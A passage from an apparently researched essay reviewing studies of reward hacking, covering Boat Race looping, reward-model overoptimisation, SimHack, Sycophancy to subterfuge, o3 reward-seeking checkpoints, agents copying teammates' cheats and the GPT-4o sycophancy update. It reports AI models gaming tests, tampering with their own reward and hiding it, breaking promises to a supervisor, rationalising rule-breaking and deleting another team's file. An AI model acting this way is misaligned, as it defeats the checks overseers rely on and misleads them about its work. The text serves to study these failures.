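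The reward depends only on agreement, and the surest way to agree is to give the same answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another model trained by majority vote, which earned full reward for two wrong answers. Asked how much sugar a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 as the maximum speed of a wheel after deriving the right formula.

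These cases fit the gradual account better than the button example does. The models did learn the task, and a reviewer would have had good reason to approve the early training. But in the majority-vote runs, the decline in performance was abrupt. As accuracy began to fall, Shafayat and colleagues saw sudden jumps in both the reward and the KL divergence from the original model. Experiments with small models on maths problems can't establish how reward hacking develops in large training runs.

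### A television, a drug fruit and a boat going nowhere

Curiosity can trap an agent too. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for surprise, measured by how badly the agents predicted what they would see next. This normally encourages exploration, since a room stops being surprising once the agent knows it. In a nine-room maze, agents given this reward plus a point for finding the goal typically learned to find the goal every time.

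The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent couldn't learn to predict the next channel, so the television kept producing reward while the rest of the maze became less surprising. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

In principle, the television could cause a gradual slide, because its advantage over the rooms grows as the agent gets to know them. However, the experiment measured how well agents learned to reach the goal, not whether they spent more and more time on the television. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) instead reward an agent for getting better at prediction, so that pure noise brings no reward, but they describe the general problem as open. *CIG* (2026) still tests another exploration method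 on a version of this problem, in several simulated worlds where the agent triggers the noise itself.

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) tried to produce something closer to addiction using the game Snake. The snake grows each time it eats a seed and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit that gave a larger reward than a seed but made the snake grow much faster, which made the rest of the game harder. Agents in this version scored worse than agents for which the fruit did nothing. But their scores levelled off instead of falling, and the agents ate only slightly more drug fruit than seeds, a difference that wasn't significant.

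The study is also a weak test of its own theory. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that would guarantee addictive behaviour, and report that their third experiment met it. But with their 8-by-8 grid and a starting length of four, the condition requires the drug fruit's reward to be more than 55 times as large as a seed's, and it was only six times as large. The experiment also left out the feature that makes values keep growing in Redish's model of addiction, since the drug fruit was only a larger ordinary reward.

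A more recent simulation produced much stronger drug-seeking. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), agents went from spending no time at a drug site to spending between 63% and 78% of their time there when the researchers switched on an "addiction" setting. These figures compare different strengths of the setting, so they show the effect of increasing its strength rather than a habit that grows over time.

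Language models can get stuck in a similar way. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of simple safety tests into text. In one of them, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. Without any training on the game, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over a single arrow. It continued even after its reasoning described this pattern.

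Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models to earn as many points as possible. The models found the same loop immediately and stayed in it. The larger of these models earned about 22 points an episode, while their hidden score for progress around the track ended near zero. Completing laps would have earned about as many points, since a much bigger model that did so without this training earned 24. But the smaller models never tried a full lap, so training could only reinforce the loop.

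One objection is that nobody had told the models to complete laps, so they had no task to abandon. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by explaining the goal to one untrained model. Its progress score rose from −9 to 22, which suggests that confusion was part of the problem, though another model reached 48 without the explanation.

They also tried to keep the models from settling too early. Some of these attempts used a second test, where a shortcut brings a penalty only if a supervisor is present. Neither giving the models credit for individual steps nor showing them more of their recent moves made a difference. A prompt to question the obvious move made them explore more at first, but they took the shortcut once they found it. A small bonus for randomness didn't help, and a larger one made their output incoherent.

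## Does reward hacking grow gradually or arrive suddenly in training?

When language models graded their own maths, some learned the task and then lost it, and in the majority-vote runs the loss was abrupt. Evidence from coding agents and OpenAI's o3 is more mixed, partly because reward hacking can grow in more than one way. A model may use the same hack more often, move on to worse hacks, or start choosing actions because it expects the grader to reward them. One of these changes can happen quickly while the others happen slowly or not at all.

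### Smooth curves and sharp turns

An early answer was that hacking arrives suddenly, once an agent is capable enough. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave agents of different abilities flawed rewards in four simulated settings. In one, a program drives a car that needs to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short journeys, but they reward the program for the cars' average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, because merging slows the traffic already on the highway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time, since one car was stuck.

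Pan and colleagues call this kind of jump a phase transition. It shows that a slightly larger network may behave very differently, not that a single agent changes suddenly. The task also allows few intermediate behaviors, because a car either merges or doesn't, just as an AI that fakes air pressure gains nothing from medium-sized domes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a smoother pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model, a network that scores text, in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models to imitate its scores. Then they optimised answers for a small model's score and checked what score the large one gave. The simplest way to do this is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The true reward, meaning the large model's score, then followed

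$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. The constant α sets how fast answers improve at first, and β sets how fast the flaws in the small model's scores cancel the improvement. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| d | True reward | Change over the last unit of d |
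| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.9 |

The true reward peaks at d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10, while the measured reward keeps rising. The decline is gradual, and the first unit past the peak lowers the true reward by only 0.1. These numbers just illustrate the shape of the curves. Best-of-n selection would need about 200 billion answers per question to reach d = 5.

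A fixed baseline would have protected the self-torturer, but here it shows the problem late, because the answers look better than the starting model's until just before d = 10. Someone who could see the true reward and compared it with its recent values would notice the decline soon after d = 5.

However, the curve describes decline as a function of distance, not training time. Best-of-n selection involves no training. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a similar curve, d(α − β ln d), but a training run can cover a lot of distance in a few steps, as the majority-vote runs did when their KL divergence suddenly jumped. A decline that is smooth in d can therefore look like a collapse when plotted against training steps.

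### How one hack takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected much more data on timing, from 325 training runs in which two small Qwen models practised programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In most runs, the prompt told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version, and if its solution passed that, it earned the same full reward as a correct solution. In the rest, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the model could earn full reward by hard-coding their answers.

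Deng and colleagues define onset as the point when a model hacks in half of all attempts. One model took much longer to reach onset than another, even though it hacked more before training. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times depending on the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems.

Chance also affects when reward hacking starts. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset in five more runs with identical settings, their predictions were off by 24% on average.

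Whether hacking seems to arrive suddenly depends partly on how we plot it. Deng and colleagues also built a simulator of these runs, which models training as a series of changes to the log-odds of each behaviour. In an invented example, a model hacks in 0.1% of attempts, and each training step raises the odds by a tenth. Hacking reaches 1% after about 25 steps and 10% after 50, then passes 50% at step 73 and 90% at step 96. The odds grow at the same rate throughout, but a person watching the percentage would see little hacking for 50 steps and then a rapid rise.

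Real runs are less regular because training can reinforce a hack only if the model produces it. Most of the runs used 256 attempts per step, 16 for each of 16 problems. If the model hacks 0.1% of the time, a step has a 23% chance of including at least one hack. With 64 attempts per problem, the chance rises to 64%. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that more attempts per problem can make hacking start earlier. Chance may also be one reason why identical settings give such different results.

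Putting easy problems first, as trainers often do, led to earlier onset of reward hacking in these experiments than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when correct solutions are rare and compete only weakly with hacks.

The training algorithm's arithmetic supports this. It compares each attempt's reward r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards for all attempts at the same problem. If a share p of the attempts earn full reward and the rest all earn the same lower amount, each successful attempt gets a push of

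$$\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

Suppose one of 16 attempts at a problem is a hack. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, training reinforces the hack with a weight of 0.88. If none of the others succeeds, the weight is 3.87, more than four times as much. Training therefore reinforces a hack most on problems where honest attempts are failing.

The simulator can forecast onset before training begins. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the larger model's median onset under eight new settings with an average error of 11%. One setting had an error of exactly zero, probably because its runs never reached onset, and without it the average is about 13%. Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four problem orders. On average, onset came 97% later with these than with four standard orders, but the loophole remained.

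Hacking spread gradually in these runs, but they don't fit the definition of a slide. A reviewer who saw the first home-made run_tests() approve a wrong answer would have rejected it. The runs with visible examples come closer, because careless solutions that passed only those examples were fairly common. Clear hard-coding, such as a program that stored the answer for a five-by-five grid and returned zero for most others, was much rarer. But hard-coding eventually dominated, so the careless solutions don't seem to be what grew.

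A better example of drift comes from OpenAI's chat models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how some of these models learned in training to mention creatures such as goblins. OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune newer models, and this loop left several models fixated on creatures. A reviewer would accept any single mention of a goblin, and the habit could grow without any model having to decide anything. The harm was slight, so this case is little evidence of whether the same process can produce dangerous behavior.

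### From flattery to tampering

A model could also progress from small hacks to large ones. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested this with a series of environments, each offering a worse way to cheat. At first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. The last environment, which was not used for training, gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward.

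The model changed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials, it also altered a file to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful, without the earlier stages, never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials, whereas the first model's rate would predict about 137 cases. The earlier stages clearly made tampering more likely, but even after them the model almost never did it.

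Training away the flattery made tampering much rarer, which suggests that the smallest and largest hacks had something in common inside the model. Tampering was still more common than in the model that had skipped the earlier stages. General harmlessness training made no significant difference to the rate of tampering.

The researchers arranged the stages and rewarded cheating in them. They also told the model that it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad for its plans. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding small hacks can lead a model to go slightly further than anything it was rewarded for. Ordinary training may not include such a convenient series of stages.

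The later paper *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a much larger effect in GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it. Fine-tuning on hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking on seriously harmful tasks from 28% to 78%. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacking that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. But the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the models may partly have learned to recognise the format. The 28% rate before fine-tuning also shows that the models often hacked seriously harmful tasks without any practice on small hacks.

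In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) looked for misbehaviour beyond reward hacking. They taught a model about hacks through synthetic documents, then trained it on programming environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. Once successful hacks passed 2% of attempts, the model's scores on six tests of other misbehaviour began to rise. Those scores stayed flat in a comparison run that used the same environments but penalised hacking.

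Serious misbehaviour began to increase here while hacking was still rare, which suggests that it did not have to develop through a long series of worsening hacks. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that hacking led to much less misbehaviour of other kinds when the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable. What a model learns from a shortcut may therefore depend on whether it treats the shortcut as cheating. If so, a series of shortcuts that all seem legitimate could affect a model's wider behaviour less than one obvious cheat, even if the series did as much damage to the task.

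Hacks can spread through reinforcement, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents can also copy them from other agents without any training.

### Does the model care about the grader?

An increase in reward hacking doesn't necessarily mean that reward has become the model's goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward shapes a policy but needn't become the policy's goal. Training strengthens whatever computation led to a highly rewarded action, so an agent that earned its reward by skipping a slow test will skip it more often. The agent may never represent the reward at all, and has no particular reason to tamper with the program that computes it.

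On this view, heavy training could leave a model with many habits, some of them bad. Changing its beliefs about the grader should then have little effect on its behavior.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They studied checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that built up o3's capabilities. These checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the model OpenAI released.

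Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each checkpoint and gave them opposite beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers didn't put this information in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it there or recognise a test.

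They gave the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences because of a problem in their pilot experiments. When a model trained to please the leadership read that EU law favored a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership wanted that style too. If only one preference were stated, it would be hard to tell a model that follows the grader from one that uses the grader as a clue to what people want.

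In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool. It then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

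The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents. The belief that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, while the opposite belief led the model to keep the promise in most attempts. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise less often than before they were given documents, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. In a test where the model could falsify a report, the gap between the two copies was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

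Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They measured the gap in log-odds, so that behaviours with different starting rates could be compared fairly:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

R₁ is how often the model uses a style when its documents say the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often it does so when they say the grader prefers the alternative. On this scale, the gap in broken promises grows from about 0.75 to 4.2. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the style gap rose across four checkpoints whenever one of the two conflicting parties was the grader. The gap changed comparatively little for conflicts between other parties, such as users and EU law.

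This is the best evidence so far that reward-seeking can build up during the training of a commercial model, but how smoothly it builds up is less certain. It rose nearly steadily on two sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on two others, and four checkpoints are too few to rule out a sudden jump between checkpoints. The honesty tests used only two checkpoints, and all the o3 results come from a single training run.

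The results count against a strong version of Turner's view, in which a trained model does not need beliefs about its grader. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the checkpoint gave up, so it made the promise and broke it.

But Turner's mechanism could have produced this behaviour. If working out what the grader checks often comes before a high reward, training will strengthen that computation like any other. The experiment also can't show whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or for some further purpose, so Turner may still be right that reward isn't the final goal, though that would do little to reassure the supervisor.

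Learning to hack seems to encourage the same tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, supplied two models whose training had led them to cheat by editing unit tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far the models' choice between two ways of writing a list followed the grader. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the hacking one for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them, though how much broader varied a lot.

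The o3 run meets one of the tests for a slide during training, but not afterwards. As far as anyone can tell, the model never decided to become more responsive to graders, but became so as a by-product of many small updates. By the end, however, it made some individual choices deliberately, so a gradual process can apparently produce an agent that no longer depends on gradual change.

### How current models compare

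OpenAI's recent models suggest that hacking can fall as well as rise from one model to the next. MIRI's overview reports a 2025 test by the evaluator METR in which a model hacked in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left the rate at 80%, and asking for methods the designer likely intended raised it to 95%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in the tasks, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026, METR recorded a higher cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than it had for any other public model.

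By December, another OpenAI model had the lowest rate in a new set of tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. These rates come from the tracker itself and from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026):

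| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Rates of hacking vary so widely that high rates can't be an unavoidable result of training capable agents. OpenAI's *safety overview gpt 6 astra* attributes the model's improvement to changes in training, from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show how much the grading contributed.

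A rate near zero also doesn't mean that a model never cheats. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. A finished model's score also can't show whether hacking rose and fell during training. A model that keeps its promises only when it expects the grader to reward honesty could still do very well on a test of honesty.

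## Does an accepted shortcut make the next one easier?

Training makes a hack more common by changing a model's weights. Vaid's 17 experiments, from November 2026, changed only what agents could see of each other's work, not the weights. They covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

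### A test that correct code can't pass

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited changing or bypassing the tests and writing special code for a test's input. An agent that found the task impossible could write ABORT and explain why. Cheating meant breaking these rules to pass the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

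Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

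Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures seem to come from teams whose records filled up naturally, so they may exaggerate the effect. Some problems invite cheating more than others, and an inviting problem would produce both the cheat in the record and the cheats that followed. A later experiment avoids this, because Vaid chose how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

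| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, but nearly all of it comes from the first accepted cheat. If tolerance built up slowly, the second and third should have mattered more than they did.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another research team found that an older Claude model copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setup.

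### Permission or a method

Vaid offers two explanations. Acceptance may work as permission, because it shows agents that the system tolerates the cheat whatever the instructions forbid. Or the cheat may simply supply a method, since correct code always fails and a teammate's code passes. Four conditions from three of the experiments, all with gpt-5.6-luna, allow a rough comparison:

| | No mention of acceptance | Told that passing code is accepted |
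| --- | --- | --- |
| No cheat in view | 4 of 68 cheated | 30 of 68 |
| Teammate's cheat in view | 54 of 84 | 81 of 84 |

Mentioning acceptance multiplies the odds of cheating by about 13 when there is no cheat to copy and by 15 when there is. Seeing a cheat multiplies them by about 29 when acceptance isn't mentioned and by 34 when it is. So each has a large effect, apparently with or without the other. The close match between the multipliers is partly luck, because the set-ups differed slightly and two of the cells depend on three or four agents.

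Seeing a teammate's cheat shows an agent how to cheat, but it also shows that a teammate was willing to. When Vaid gave lone agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet of code, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 without it. This increase was much smaller than the one from seeing a teammate's cheat. But in the same experiment, attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference, and it should have if the permission explanation were right.

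Other results give mixed support to the permission explanation. Adding a one-line note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate cut copying from 96% to 68%. That is a big drop, but two-thirds of the agents still copied the cheat despite the reported penalty. The results with warnings from honest agents fit the explanation better. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it labelled the cheat accepted.

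Vaid also examined the internals of an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe that detects a statement that cheating is allowed. On a scale where working alone scores 0 and an explicit statement of permission scores 1, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds only a little evidence.

Seeing honest work fail may be a third influence. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of the agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. These agents had not been shown a cheat, but they may have concluded that honest work would not pass the test.

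### The same agent, the next problem

A slide happens only if an agent's own shortcuts make its later ones easier, and the evidence for that is thinner. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when Vaid presented it as a teammate's. An agent's own record therefore seems to influence it nearly as much as other agents' records do.

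Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Most of the first group had probably also cheated on the first problem, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a cheat from the effect of cheating. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate fell to 39%, so most of the effect seems to have carried over through the conversation itself.

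The cheat also spread through networks in which no work carried a label. In each of 12 networks, 256 agents worked for five rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always worked honestly. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The totals suggest that these were different agents in separate networks, and it's unclear why the cheat didn't spread there.

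Every agent in these experiments faced the same kind of faulty test, so the results measure whether a cheat becomes more common but not whether small cheats lead to bigger ones. The first cheat also broke an explicit rule, so it would fail the first test for a slide unless the reviewer was as undemanding as Vaid's automatic check.

### "The team norm"

Vaid's agents often said they copied the shortcut because it had been accepted. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether agents pick up each other's excuses as well as each other's cheats. The 1,260 agents worked on similar impossible tasks in teams of three, with a scripted fourth agent added to each team. In a third of the teams, the scripted agent announced that it had hard-coded the answer and that "everyone does it with these broken suites". In another third, it announced that it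 had left the test failing and explained why. In the remaining third, it said nothing.

With a silent teammate, 62.9% of agents cheated. A cheating teammate raised that to 66.2%, and an honest one lowered it to 55.7%. These averages hide large differences between models, some of which behaved the same way whatever the teammate did. The two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol always did, and in 86% of cases it had written the wrong answer into its code before the fourth agent posted anything. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which usually tried an honest solution first, cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one.

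One cheat seems to have much less influence here than in Vaid's experiments. One likely reason is that every agent had both permission and pressure to cheat from the start. Each agent read in its instructions that its task would be accepted when all tests passed, and that its previous three attempts had failed.

Excuses did spread. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those with a cheating teammate described the act as normal practice, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent teammate. One agent, a Kimi model, wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites" after learning of this norm from a single message.

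Comparing only the cheaters can mislead, because the message also changed who cheated. The extra cheaters might be the ones who cited the norm, while everyone else reasoned as before. With a silent teammate, 47 of 60 DeepSeek agents cheated, and one of them called it normal. With a cheating teammate, 59 cheated and 21 called it normal. Even if all 12 extra cheaters were among those 21, nine other cheaters also called it normal, so the message probably changed how some agents justified cheating that they would have done anyway. Claims of normality are hard to code reliably, and the two AI judges agreed only moderately, but a human coder who checked a sample found an even clearer difference.

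### Who decides that a step is reasonable?

An agent that cites a team norm can defend its shortcut, and so can an agent on a slide. The first test for a slide is whether a fair reviewer would accept the defence. An agent may not be a fair reviewer of its own step, because it may be engaged in motivated reasoning, starting from the conclusion it wants and looking for arguments to support it.

In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to complete tasks without lying or revealing confidences. One agent knew that Alice and Carol had each privately refused to work with Bob, who could do only one of the tasks. It considered giving a reason for its plan that it acknowledged was false, but by the end of its reasoning it had concluded that "it's not a lie".

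The excuse often narrows a rule rather than rejecting it. In an earlier study, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Ozer and Nti found that agents called the tests "the source of truth" or treated the ban on cheating as a rule for "the normal case". They compare this to what the criminologist David Matza called drift, in which people accept a norm in general but suspend it in their current situation.

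The instructions may have been ambiguous, in which case the agents' reading was at least partly sincere. When one added sentence stated which instruction took priority, the agents did not cheat in any of the 280 episodes. Without it, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time in matching conditions. But those five could have resolved the ambiguity honestly, as the two Claude models did, and they mostly chose the reading that passed the tests.

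Models can also acknowledge a risk and still dismiss it. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) examined the reasoning of eight models that had to decide whether to escalate a risk. They acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of runs, but used a financial argument to dismiss it in 6.4% of ordinary runs and 11.9% of runs where their instructions included a profit mandate. In many other runs, they used financial arguments to support escalation, for example that a lawsuit would cost more than an investigation. The mandate affected whether models used such arguments for or against escalation.

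Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains how training could produce motivated reasoning even if nobody rewards the reasoning itself. When breaking a rule earns more reward than keeping it, after any penalties, training can favour an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle instead of as evidence of what its developers want.

Training that rewards a shortcut can also reinforce the reasoning that led to it. Suppose that before each task, an agent tells itself either that special-casing a test is against the rules or that the rule wasn't meant for broken tests. It cheats 10% of the time after the first thought and 90% of the time after the second. If cheating earns a reward of 1 and an honest failure earns 0, the first thought leads to an average reward of 0.1 and the second to 0.9. Training will therefore strengthen the second, even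 though the grader never sees the agent's reasoning.

Experiments with AI models have found such a trend. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that models trained to act against a set of written principles produced more and more strained justifications as training went on. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found the same when developers had trained the principles into the model beforehand. The models in that study kept their rule against causing harm but narrowed it until it no longer covered the harmful request they were given.

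The habit of rationalising can also pass from one model to another. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained new models on the answers of a model that rationalised taking gambles, and the new models began to rationalise too. This could happen even when the training data contained only dilemmas in which either answer was allowed, so a reviewer checking the data for broken rules would have found none.

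An agent's defence of any single step is weaker evidence that the step was reasonable than it seems. If the agent's standards adjust to fit what it is rewarded for, it will always have a reason, and a reviewer who shares those standards will usually agree. A more informative test is whether the agent would have accepted the same argument for an option with a lower reward.

Past choices can shift standards too. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021), a work of economic theory, describes a person who judges her choices by a mixture of two standards:

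$$\rho = (1-\gamma)\,u + \gamma\,v$$

Here u is her default standard, v is a rationale she picks from a set of acceptable ones, and γ is the rationale's weight. She picks the rationale and her next action together to bring her whole record as close as possible to the best one she could have had.

Suppose an engineer's default standard is thoroughness, which scores a skipped test at −1 and a completed one at 0. Speed is also an acceptable standard, and it scores a skip at +2. With γ at one half, a skip is worth 0.5 to her once she adopts speed. Her choice this week can then depend on what she did last week, even though the test is the same. If she ran the test last week, she can stay with thoroughness, run it again and have no regret. If she skipped it, staying with thoroughness would leave her with a regret of 1, but adopting speed and skipping again leaves her with none. When γ is below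 a third, adopting speed reduces her regret but doesn't justify a second skip.

The same formula fits an employee who is rewarded for past performance and can influence how the boss measures it. AI developers are often in that position when they review their own decisions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that competition pushes AI companies to see their own work as inherently beneficial, and that this keeps unwelcome thoughts from arising at all. He called it motivated cognition. His claim is hard to test from outside, and he founded and leads LawZero, a non-profit AI lab built on a different approach. But one company has published a fairly detailed account of such a decision.

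### How an update made GPT-4o a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI typically tests many small changes separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates the result. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

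Testing changes separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.6 points, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2. An engineer who tested each change alone would find a real benefit and a model that was still candid.

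OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, and it passed. The automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk for some time.

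The warnings came from expert testers, who talk to each model before launch. Some felt that this model's behaviour was slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

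This fits two of the tests for a slide well, because each change could be defended and the harm came from combining them. Nobody seems to have decided to prefer flattery to usefulness. But the changes arrived in a single release, and the effect was obvious within days. The episode is better evidence that harmless-looking steps can add up to harm than that such harm can build unnoticed over a long period.

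OpenAI's conduct may be closer to reward capture than the model's. User approval was supposed to indicate whether the update was good for users, and when the two seemed to diverge, OpenAI followed approval, though it soon reversed the decision. This account comes from OpenAI, and a company looks better if several reasonable changes combined badly than if it let a single bad change through. OpenAI doesn't report removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered, so the feedback signal could have caused most of the harm.

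### What counted as safe on the shuttle

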